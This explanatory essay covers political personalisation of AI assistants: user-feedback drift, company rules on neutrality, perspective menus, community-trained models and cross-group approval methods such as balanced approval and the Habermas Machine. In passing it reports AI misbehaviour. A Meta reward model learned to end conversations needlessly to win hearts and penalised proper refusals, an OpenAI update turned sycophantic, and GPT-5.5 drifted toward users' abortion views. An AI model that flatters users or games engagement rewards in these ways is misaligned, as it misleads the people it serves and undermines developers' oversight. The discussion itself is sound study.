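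Törnberg and colleagues also propose testing updates against audiences with different political compositions. A developer could train one version of an update on the feedback as it arrived and another on a balanced sample. If the two versions answered contested questions differently, the developer would know that the audience's politics were influencing the model and could correct this before release.

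These remedies are meant for general-purpose systems. A Catholic publisher that offers its readers a Catholic study assistant wants it to learn from people who know the tradition, and pooling their feedback with everyone else's would defeat that purpose.

### What companies do with users' reactions

The training experiment shows that lopsided feedback can shift a model's answers, but its design exaggerates the effect. Users are currently sorted by party much less sharply than the experiment's 90/10 split. Every simulated Democrat judged answers by the party's overall opinion, so if 55% of Democrats supported one answer and 45% another, all the simulated Democrats preferred the first. Real feedback would be less uniform, and little of it would concern the questions that most divide the parties. Small open models with adapters may also respond differently from a large commercial system.

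The least certain step is whether people would notice the differences between models. Törnberg and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between the copies they had trained, but they suggest a blind experiment that would. An average difference of a few points in political margin may be too subtle to change many choices. Republicans turned to Grok for fact-checks at a time when Americans saw its answers as left-leaning, so a system's reputation can outweigh its answers. If reputation matters most, an owner's public statements may do more to divide users between systems than gradual changes in the answers.

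The paper is dated 25 September 2026, and no one seems to have published a reply or independent replication yet. Evidence about commercial training is therefore the best available check on it.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system at Meta. The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart (a "Love Reaction"), which they did for about 0.1% of answers. The researchers combined this reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and penalised drift from the starting model. They then tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

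| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Increase in hearts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 9.7% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 28% | 2.8% |

In all three versions, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3. The main visible change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The most heavily trained version also learned to end conversations unnecessarily, because people often leave a heart when saying goodbye. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the moderate version.

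This is some reassurance about the spiral. The hearts came mostly from personal conversations, and the side effects gave Meta a commercial reason to limit the hearts' influence. But Han and colleagues also found that their reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused a request. Declining to take sides on abortion could be penalised in the same way, so user feedback might erode political restraint even if nobody rated answers with politics in mind.

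OpenAI's experience is less reassuring, because its usual checks missed the problem. The small group of users who tried the sycophantic update liked it, and most of the company's tests looked good. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Political drift could be harder to catch, since a company that tests a conservative-leaning model mainly on conservative users may see only that they are pleased. OpenAI reversed the update within days of noticing the problem, so a spiral need not continue once a developer recognises it and wants to stop it.

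Outsiders cannot tell how many companies face this risk. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined developers' privacy policies and found that all of them use people's chats for training by default, and that most, but not all, let users opt out. But developers can train on chats without treating them as judgments of which answers are better, so these policies do not show that any model is learning its users' political preferences.

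AI developers have become less transparent overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of developers, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Some of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that includes AI companies, rated developers' progress on sharing user feedback in 2025–2026 as "moderate".

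To assess the risk of a spiral, outsiders would need to know how much of a model's reward comes from its own users, whether the developer excludes political conversations, and whether it corrects for an audience that leans one way. Developers could publish all of this without releasing any chats.

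## Shared limits with room for variation inside them

Few people would mind if an assistant wrote more formally to one user than to another, but most would object if it gave Republicans and Democrats different dates for the same election. Developers could therefore make some of an assistant's behavior the same for everyone and let groups or individuals choose the rest. They would still have to decide which behavior to standardize, and someone would have to decide whether developers should make that choice at all.

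### Three tiers of limits

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) worked out such a scheme for models that adapt to a single user. They note that many of the same benefits and risks arise when small communities choose models that suit them.

In their account, the same feature often brings both a benefit and a risk. An assistant that respects a user's values may also reinforce the user's biases, and when this happens to enough people, society becomes more polarised. People may come to depend too much on a more useful assistant. Personalisation also takes work, and minorities may have to do more of this work because the defaults suit them least.

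The risks depend partly on how a developer learns about users. A model that infers people's traits from their conversations is more likely to profile them and invade their privacy, while one that learns from their explicit ratings is more likely to keep giving them what they already like. Kirk and colleagues do not rank the risks by likelihood or severity, and they rely partly on research about social media and recommendation systems.

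They propose limits in three tiers, where a rule in a lower tier cannot override one in a higher tier:

- The law forbids some personalisation outright, such as adapting a model to incite genocide or produce child abuse material.
- Each developer sets further limits on behaviour that is legal but risky or disputed. One might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another allows only centrist positions.
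- Users decide everything else, such as the reading level, the style and what the model remembers.

This scheme specifies who sets each limit but gives little guidance on where to set it. Most political and religious questions fall in the middle tier, where companies decide, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may be motivated partly by profit. If one company allows only centrist positions and its rival allows far-right ones, people can still sort themselves between the two, so limits that differ between companies do little to prevent fragmentation.

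### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

The October edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override root rules, which are mostly prohibitions. Only OpenAI can change system rules, for example to suit a user's age. The instructions of developers who build products on the models rank third, followed by those of users and then guidelines.

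The difference between the last two levels matters most for politics. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, but the model can set a guideline aside because of context or the user's history. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly waived the guideline against swearing.

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level defaults in the February 2025 edition. The October edition states that in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalisation should never override anything above the guideline level. Together, these rules mean that ChatGPT may argue a conservative case for a user who asks for one, but should not start giving more conservative answers because it remembers that she is a Republican.

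OpenAI's models do not always behave this way. In Timoneda's audit, GPT-5.5 moved towards users' views on abortion. The users had pressed it for a direct answer, which might count as asking it to drop neutrality, but not as asking it to agree with them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

Companies that build on OpenAI's models have more freedom. OpenAI encourages them to respect the limit on personalisation but does not require them to. They can also give a model a specialised role, but they cannot present it as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda, according to the news site Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. A Catholic publisher could therefore offer a Catholic study assistant, provided readers knew what it was.

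OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates. The December 2025 update added rules for users aged 13 to 17, and the 18 August 2026 update clarified how models should relate to teenagers and respond to false premises. Neither summary mentions a change to the levels of authority or to the default on contested questions.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 also has layers. A short list of absolute prohibitions includes helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Businesses that use Claude can change its defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can change them further if the business allows it. Businesses cannot remove certain protections for users. For example, Claude should always direct someone to emergency services when a life is at risk.

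The constitution compares Claude's role on contested political questions to that of a judge or civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information in neutral language and not volunteer its own opinion. This restraint applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly, even if some people dislike it.

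The two companies therefore want much the same default but put it into practice differently. OpenAI labels its rules with the level of authority needed to change them, so an outsider can compare a model's behaviour with a specific rule. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment, which may work better in unforeseen situations but is harder to audit. Claude also does not always follow its default. Its restraint on abortion was uneven in Timoneda's audit.

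### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a father tells an assistant that he belongs to a strict religious community and that his 14-year-old daughter has stopped believing. He asks whether to keep her in the community's school, and how to bring her back to the faith. A system with shared limits might divide its answer like this:

| Layer | What the father can change | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|
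| Facts | Nothing | The legal requirements for schooling, and the qualifications pupils need for college |
| Protection of the daughter | Nothing | No help with beating her, locking her up or forcing her to marry |
| Contested values | The perspective, if he asks | By default, several views of a parent's duty to pass on a faith; on request, reasoning from within his own tradition |
| Tone | Anything, even by implication | Devout or secular language, brief or detailed advice |

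The daughter is not part of the conversation and has not chosen her father's perspective. Kirk and colleagues suggest that personalisation could be justified by the philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows people to live as they like if they do not harm others. The principle protects her from violence, but it is less clear how it applies to a school that does not teach evolution, which one parent regards as a harm and another as a protection from harm.

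A developer could limit the second row to serious harms that the law recognises and treat the rest as contested. The father would then receive advice that many people dislike, but the developer would not be using a safety rule to decide how people may raise their children.

The first row has to cover omissions as well as false statements. An assistant that reasons within the father's tradition could fail to mention that the school offers no recognised qualifications without saying anything untrue. A perspective can change how much weight the answer gives to this fact, but the answer should still include any fact that would matter to almost anyone making the decision.

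If the daughter asked for help herself, OpenAI's rules for teenagers would apply. They tell the model to encourage the involvement of "parents, guardians and other trusted adults or professionals" when there is a credible risk. The inclusion of other trusted adults and professionals is important to a girl who is afraid of her parents. If her community ran its own assistant and could delete this protection, she would lose it where she was most likely to need it.

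### A menu of perspectives

Andrew Hall is concerned with the third row. In his example, a user reads a balanced summary of the debate over whether to restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors, then asks what she should think. A chatbot that remembers her interest in trans inclusion could give her the best case against restrictions without saying that it had tailored the answer. She might never learn of data suggesting that some treatments may be harmful, or that several European countries have adopted more restrictive guidelines.

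In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall proposes that chatbots offer users a menu of labelled perspectives, such as an LGBTQ+ rights lens and a conservative social values lens. The user picks one, so the model does not have to guess. It also does not have to rely on signs of what people want to hear, which Hall thinks will pull a model towards agreeing with them.

Hall built a rough prototype with Google's Gemini. It first gives a neutral answer, following instructions he drew from the system prompts of Claude, OpenAI's models and Grok. The user can then request an answer from one of several political personas, each a version of Gemini with a different prompt and a recommended set of sources.

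Hall also sketches two other designs. One shows answers from different perspectives side by side. This guarantees that people see more than one view, but it may annoy them, and someone must choose which views to pair. The other has people pick a persona before they start, but most conversations are not about politics, and users may forget what they picked. Hall has not yet tested whether any of these designs leaves people better informed. He thinks companies should study that, as well as how much usage they would lose by making people choose.

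A menu of personas partly protects against uniformity by giving people easy access to arguments that the default answer omits or compresses. But a short menu represents the range of opinion only roughly, so someone who is liberal about marriage and conservative about taxes may find no persona that fits. Hall suggests that political groups could help create the personas, or companies could open a marketplace where any group can offer one. Either would reduce the risk of caricature, though in a marketplace the company would still decide which personas people see first.

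The menu would probably have mixed effects on division. The danger in Egorov and Sonin's model is that people mistake tailored information for neutral information, and someone who has just selected "conservative" is unlikely to do that. But knowing about the tailoring may not prevent it from influencing them, since people who noticed a slant in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues were still influenced by it. Most people would probably also pick their own side's persona, as they did with the chatbots in the study by He and colleagues.

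The separate sets of sources are the riskiest part of Hall's prototype, because they could make the personas differ in accuracy as well as slant, as those two chatbots did. A safer menu would use the same sources and factual findings for every persona and change only the weight they get. Giving the neutral answer first also helps, because people who then choose opposite personas have at least read the same account.

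### Many communities under a few common rules

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) would give groups much more control. The team, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that societies hold together because they have ways of resolving conflicts, such as courts and legislatures, that the losers still regard as legitimate, not because their members share values. Trying to align everyone's AI to one set of values may therefore do harm by imposing some groups' values on others.

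They also argue that appropriate behaviour depends on the setting, which a central developer often knows little about. They cite research in which software gave drag queens' posts high toxicity scores for words that would be insults elsewhere but are playful among drag queens. A stricter common rule against offensive language would have removed more of these posts.

Under Leibo and colleagues' proposal, one company supplies a base model and is responsible for fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards. Communities and app developers make their own copies and adapt them with written rules, further training and feedback from members. An assistant for writing comedy in a religiously conservative country could behave differently from one for a secular country, even though both came from the same base model. Leibo and colleagues compare this to polycentric governance, the political scientist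 Elinor Ostrom's term for a system with many centres of authority.

This would protect diversity between groups better than a menu would, because a community could change what its model does in ways that no central designer had thought of. It would protect diversity within each group less well. Every member benefits from a well-trained community model whether or not they help train it, so Leibo and colleagues expect too few to help. Those who do may be the most committed members, and a model trained mainly by them could be stricter than the community as a whole.

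The proposal does less to prevent social division. Leibo and colleagues expect people to sort themselves into fairly homogeneous groups. They see an advantage in this, because an app for a particular community can know what its users consider appropriate without collecting private information about them. They also want each system to keep learning from its own users. Törnberg and colleagues' models drifted apart under these conditions. Pooling feedback across communities would limit the drift, but it would also remove much of the local control the proposal is meant to provide.

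Leibo and colleagues have some answers to this concern. People may belong to many communities and use those communities' AI systems for different purposes, as they already do with different apps. Users learn nothing about their friends' beliefs from a chatbot's opinion, whereas a slanted social media feed seems to show what their friends believe. The team knew of no evidence that training chatbots to be neutral reduces polarisation, and thought it could even backfire, since some people are outraged when a chatbot stays neutral on a question they think has a right answer.

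The first answer depends on how people use AI. A woman who has one assistant at her church and another at work will encounter more than one set of values, but someone who uses a single assistant for everything will not. Leaving a community may also be hard. Leibo and colleagues admit that their system works best when people can switch easily, and that close ties may prevent this. The father's daughter, for example, would find it harder to change communities than to change apps.

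The common rules would also need to be more definite. Leibo and colleagues raise the case of an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They say that whether the supplier of the base model should prevent this depends on the circumstances and the law. If facts belong to the shared layer, though, the supplier has a clear reason to refuse, because the network is asking for a falsehood and not for a different way of weighing values. A supplier can enforce that refusal by cutting off a customer who uses its servers, but it has little control over a model that anyone can download and retrain.

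### Who draws the line

The public is an obvious choice to set the common rules, and companies have already experimented with public input. The writer Andy Masley warns in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that majority control can be oppressive. He describes a town where 80% of people are Catholic and 10% are Muslim. If residents vote on everything anyone builds there, the Muslims will probably never get a mosque. Liberal democracies avoid this by combining majority rule with limits on what a majority can impose. Christians are a majority in the United States, for example, but they cannot make other people go to church.

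Masley applies this to the demand that AI models represent the majority's opinions. He thinks such models would become much more conservative than many of the people making the demand expect. He cites a poll in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, positively than negatively, although he concedes that some may have confused Davis with Thomas Jefferson. He would rather communities with radically different beliefs had powerful models of their own, with none claiming to represent all good people.

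This is a good argument for keeping the contested values in the father's question open to choice. A national majority should not decide what his assistant can say in favour of his faith, just as the town should not decide whether the Muslims get a mosque. The argument applies equally to protecting the daughter from the majority in her own community.

Masley is less convincing about the companies. He is glad that today's models share many of the values of educated city dwellers, and he sees no democratic injustice in a company building a private product that leaves out views he thinks are wrong. But a default used by hundreds of millions of people can impose one group's outlook, whether that group is a majority or a few employees. If the town should not vote on the mosque, the owner of most of its land should not have the final say either. Limits on majorities therefore need to come with limits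 on developers, at least for systems that few people can avoid.

Bringing in outsiders with different values is hard. Masley quotes an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who spent two years helping to set up an ethics board for Google with nine independent members. One was Kay Coles James, then president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose past remarks about gay and transgender people led to protests. Several members, including James, left within about a week, and Google abandoned the board. Any body that sets limits for a whole society will include people whom many of a company's staff find offensive.

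Governments can also set these limits. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Hall points out that this exception leaves room for personalisation, since a model may argue for one side if the user asks. A menu of perspectives would meet the condition more clearly than a model that guesses which one the user wants, because users could see which perspective they were getting.

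The order applies to what the government buys, so it does not directly restrict what other people can use. Masley's objection would be much stronger if it did. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which many Americans would regard as taking a side. A later government could keep the rest of the wording and name a different dogma. Companies may also find it cheaper to sell everyone the version they adjusted for federal buyers, and the government's idea of neutrality would then reach private users too.

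The White House budget office issued guidance on carrying out the order in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must ask sellers for documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and for a way for users to report biased answers. The guidance does not set a minimum score for models. Contracts must let an agency charge the seller for removing a system if the agency cancels because the seller broke the rules and failed to fix the problem.

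This approach avoids having officials approve individual answers, but it relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects to such self-assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used their own models to grade their models' political bias, and his research found that such grades often differ from how Americans perceive the same answers. The order's effect on models is hard to judge. The *Washington Post*'s test in June 2026, three months after the agencies' deadline, found that most chatbots leaned left, but it did not examine what agencies had bought.

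### When people dispute what counts as a fact

Every version of shared limits treats facts as common to all groups, which gives great power to whoever decides what counts as a fact. A developer that classifies its own political judgment as fact puts it beyond users' control, while one that classifies an established fact as opinion creates false balance. For example, when a user asked Gemini in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, it replied that this was up to each person to decide.

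The boundary between questions of fact and questions of value is disputed, and some words, such as "harm", involve both. Whether strict religious schooling harms children depends partly on what counts as harm. A secular parent may count the loss of career options, while a devout one may count the loss of faith. Even when people agree on what to measure, they may disagree about which studies to trust. Leibo and colleagues think it is probably impossible to state facts in a way that every interest group will accept as neutral.

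A blurred boundary still has clear cases on either side. The date of an election clearly belongs on one side and the existence of God on the other, even without a theory of facts and values. An assistant can often separate harder questions into parts. Asked about the school, it could say what share of pupils gain a qualification, what researchers have found about former pupils' health and family ties, and how reliable those findings are. The father would then decide how much each of these matters. Where experts disagree about the evidence, the assistant should say so and give their reasons.

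The shared layer should therefore be fairly small. A claim belongs there only if the evidence for it is strong and the developer is willing to publish its reasons and correct its mistakes. The drawback is that some true claims would be left open to dispute, but it would be harder for a developer to protect its opinions by calling them facts.

Hall also relies on openness. He accepts that deciding when evidence is settled is enormously difficult, and does not expect developers to get it right at first. He wants them to document when a model stays neutral, when it asserts a conclusion and how they checked this. Outside organisations would verify that these accounts are clear and accurate, but would not tell companies where to draw the line, because Hall does not want experts to impose a single view of what counts as evidence.

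Openness works less well with people who distrust the sources, as some conservatives may have done in the experiment by He and colleagues. Publishing a longer list of fact-checking sites would not persuade them. Leibo and colleagues suggest seeking a compromise that a limited number of groups can accept. This would mean asking people from those groups to judge the answers.

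## Choosing answers that opposing groups both accept

A developer who chooses an assistant's answers by pooling everyone's judgments favours the larger group. The developer can instead use cross-group approval, which means preferring answers that people on opposing sides accept over answers with the highest average support. Everyone then gets the same assistant, but the smaller group's objections still count.

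### Three rules for the same ratings

Suppose two groups make up 60% and 40% of a population, and a developer must choose between three answers to a divisive question. The developer could use any of these rules:

- **Highest average:** add up everyone's approval, so that each group counts in proportion to its size.
- **Highest minimum:** look only at the group that likes an answer least, and choose the answer for which that figure is highest.
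- **Highest product:** multiply the groups' approval rates together. The consultation platform Polis uses this form, and Huang and colleagues used it to choose principles for their public constitution.

| Answer | Approval in the 60% group | Approval in the 40% group | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 66% | 30% | 0.27 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
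| C | 20% | 85% | 46% | 20% | 0.17 |

Averaging selects A, which fewer than a third of the smaller group accept. The minimum and the product both select B, although fewer people approve of it overall (60 in every 100, compared with 66 for A).

The minimum and the product can rank answers differently. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one approved of a fourth answer, B would still have the higher minimum, by 60% to 50%. The fourth answer would have the higher product, by 0.475 to 0.36, because a large gain for one group can outweigh a smaller loss for the other.

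Neither rule accounts for group size, so the result depends heavily on which groups the developer recognises. Suppose the larger group includes a religious community that makes up 10% of the population. Its members' ratings were already part of the 60% group's figures, but the developer now counts them separately.

| Answer | Rest of the larger group (50%) | Religious community (10%) | Smaller group (40%) | Minimum | Product |
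|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0.20 |
| B | 70% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 0.04 |
| C | 14% | 50% | 85% | 14% | 0.06 |

Nobody has changed their mind, and the averages are the same as before. But B has gone from first to last under both rules, and all three rules now pick A.

### Balanced approval as a definition of neutrality

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a study led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a rule of this kind to define political neutrality. The rule first excludes any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Economists call the remaining answers the Pareto frontier. The rule then selects whichever of these has the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. The researchers call this answer the point of maximum equal approval.

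Without the first step, the method could choose an answer that only 10% of each side accept, because that answer is perfectly balanced. In the two-group example, A, B and C are all on the frontier, and B is chosen because its gap is zero. The researchers show that choosing by the smallest difference, the smallest ratio or the highest minimum gives the same answer if approval can shift smoothly from one side to the other. With only a few answers to choose from, these methods can give different results, but the choice of method made little difference in this study.

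The researchers tested the definition on 20 issues that divide Americans mainly over values, such as abortion, gun control and carbon taxes. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit users, ranging in tone from neutral to angry. (They had to write one neutral question themselves.) Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. The researchers aimed for about 150 words per answer.

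The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans online, of whom 45% were conservative, 15% moderate and 40% liberal. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers grouped people by their position on each issue, not by party, so the same person could be on the conservative side about guns and the liberal side about the minimum wage. Most participants took a mix of conservative and liberal positions.

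Approval runs from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve). The last column shows how often each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Best balanced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% of issues |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
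| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

People who disagreed about an issue could therefore accept the same answer. On average, their approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower than their approval of an argument for their own side. This matters for fragmentation because people have little reason to leave a shared assistant for a partisan one if they like its answers almost as much.

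Grok's default answers show why balance alone is not enough. Liberals and conservatives approved of them almost equally, but on 95% of issues another answer would have pleased at least one side more without pleasing the other less. The balance also came partly from favoring different sides on different issues. Liberals liked Grok's answers on abortion more than conservatives did, and the reverse was true for deportation.

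On some issues, the balanced answer lost more approval than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for an argument for their own side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. The researchers attribute these losses to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

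Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, which the researchers describe as high approval. On this scale, 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", so a score just above 0.60 is closer to indifference than to agreement. Answers to angry questions also scored lower than answers to neutral ones, and people may well be angry when they ask a chatbot about politics.

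Rating an answer is also different from choosing an assistant. People who approved of an answer tended to say they would use the AI again, but in He and colleagues' experiment, most participants picked a chatbot that shared their politics. Nobody has yet let people choose between a balanced assistant and a partisan one and tracked which they kept using.

### What happens when a model is told to be neutral

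A developer can make a model's answers seem less one-sided without retraining it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 judgments of their slant (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. People perceived about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they saw as the least slanted.

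The researchers then told models to take a neutral stance. People, especially Republicans, saw less slant in the new answers, and they rated those answers as better. Harrison gives the death penalty as an example. An Alibaba model's answer had favored abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. The answer from a Google model told to be neutral included strong arguments on both sides and mentioned that American states remain divided.

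Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest for quality. This seems to conflict with the Berkeley results, in which each side preferred an argument for its own position. One explanation is that people call an answer slanted partly because they think it is poor. The Berkeley researchers avoided this problem by deciding in advance which side each argument would take, so their study is the better evidence, and it suggests that balance lowers approval somewhat.

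Removing slant is also less demanding than winning approval. A chatbot can avoid favouring either side of the death penalty debate by refusing to discuss it, but this probably won't satisfy supporters or opponents.

### A machine that drafts common ground

Both of these studies asked people to judge answers that models had already written. The Habermas Machine, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, writes new statements from the opinions of the people who will judge them. Its name comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how citizens can reach agreement through fair discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

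1. About five people each write a short opinion in private on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system then runs a simulated election with these predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show.
4. The participants rank the drafts they see, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
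5. The system drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms, and the participants vote again.

The researchers compared the machine with people by forming 75 groups and appointing one member of each as a mediator, who earned a bonus for writing statements the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine could revise their statements in this test. In other experiments, participants preferred the machine's revised statements to its first ones about two-thirds of the time.

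The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. This score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no change. But opinions seemed to converge similarly in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so mediation itself may matter more than whether a human or a machine does it.

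This convergence means less division but also less variety of opinion. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and minorities in 20% to 26%. The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for having fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused these shifts, but they measured opinions soon after the discussions, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

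The machine's election gives each person one vote and ignores which side they are on, instead of applying the minimum or the product. If everyone in the 60% group preferred A to B, such an election would choose A. Any protection for the minority therefore has to come from the drafts and the criticisms. The criticisms seemed to help. The minority made up 29% of divided groups on average, and in an analysis of the wording, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

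The system is built on an old model, and no outside team seems to have repeated the experiments. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the original results and how to make such a system fair, but reports no new test.

Critics have mostly questioned the design rather than the figures. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that participants only write opinions and vote, both in private, and never have to defend their views to one another. A language model produced the discussion questions from examples the designers had written, and the designers removed any that seemed likely to offend. Palomo Hernández accepts that participants could choose the questions instead. The deeper objection is that the process must end in an agreed statement, even if the participants' positions are irreconcilable. *Accountable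 Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's similar argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with the freedom to reason together that deliberation is supposed to provide.

How much these criticisms matter depends on what the machine is used for. Replacing a citizens' assembly, where people meet and argue, with private participation would be a serious loss. The privacy matters much less if a developer uses the method to write a chatbot's default answer on abortion, because the company would usually decide that answer without any public discussion.

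### Vague answers and shared mistakes

An answer can win approval by taking no position. "Immigration is a complex issue, and leaders should weigh every concern carefully" would offend few people, but nobody would learn anything from it. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, the neutral answers that people preferred were more likely to contain words such as "complex" and "careful".

The Pareto frontier gives some protection against vague answers, because it excludes a vague answer when both sides prefer a specific one. But this works only if someone has written the specific answer. Developers could test usefulness separately, for example by asking people to state each side's best argument after reading an answer. An answer would fail this test if people couldn't do so, no matter how many of them approved of it.

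People can also approve of false answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests that the rule should encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments against their own side. The prediction is reasonable, but the study did not test it, and it covers only errors that favour one side. Neither side has a reason to object to a mistake they share. DiGiuseppe and Robison easily found people in both parties who held economic beliefs that most economists reject. If such a belief is common enough, an answer that confirms it could score higher with both parties than an answer that corrects it.

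The best approach is to test answers for accuracy first, then count approval only for those that pass. If a developer combined accuracy and approval in a single score, enough approval could make up for a false claim.

This can make agreement harder. If B in the two-group example contained a false claim, the developer would have to drop B, and both cross-group rules would then choose A, which only 30% of the smaller group accept. The developer would do better to write an accurate version of B and test that, although the corrected version might have less support. Hall told Harrison that people may see bias in an answer simply because it is presented as fact. He and his colleagues plan to test this on subjects where the facts are clear.

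### Vetoes for some groups, silence for others

Under the minimum rule, the group that likes an answer least determines its score. Members of that group can therefore gain by giving the lowest possible rating to everything except their favourite. The same tactic works under the product rule. Tessler and colleagues warn that people may exaggerate when a system compares the strength of their preferences, and say that rankings avoid this comparison. But an election that counts individual rankings, like the one in the Habermas Machine, again favours the majority.

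Small groups can become very powerful. If a developer recognises a group that makes up 2% of the population and treats everyone else as a second group, the two have equal influence, so each member of the small group counts 49 times as much as anyone else. If the small group consisted of Holocaust deniers, they could give every accurate answer about the Holocaust a score close to zero.

Developers therefore need a threshold. The Berkeley researchers suggest a method that finds the main positions on an issue from the spread of opinion in the population. If the developer asks for four positions, the method guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population. If the developer asks for 20, the threshold falls to a twentieth. The threshold is easy to inspect, but someone still has to choose the number of positions, and groups below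 it have no guarantee.

Dissenters inside a recognised group can be overlooked too, because one member's disapproval lowers the group's score only slightly. Splitting the group might help, but it would also give more groups a veto. It would be safer to use cross-group approval only for questions not already settled by shared limits, such as protections against violence.

Equal approval can also be unfair when one side has power over the other. In apartheid South Africa, an answer about voting rights that both Black and white citizens accepted might well have recommended slow reform, because many white citizens would have rejected immediate equality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* replies that less powerful groups are often minorities, which gain influence when both sides count equally. It adds that people often dispute which side is more powerful. The first reply fails for South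 Africa, where the less powerful group was the majority. The researchers accept that giving one side more weight may sometimes be right.

### Showing the disagreement as well

Some political theorists would distrust the search for agreement even if an answer is accurate and every group has had a fair hearing. Chantal Mouffe argued in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999) that conflict is permanent in politics and that every consensus excludes someone. She thought democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight for opposing programmes but accept each other's right to do so. She warned that if politics offers people no real alternatives, they may express their anger through extremist movements.

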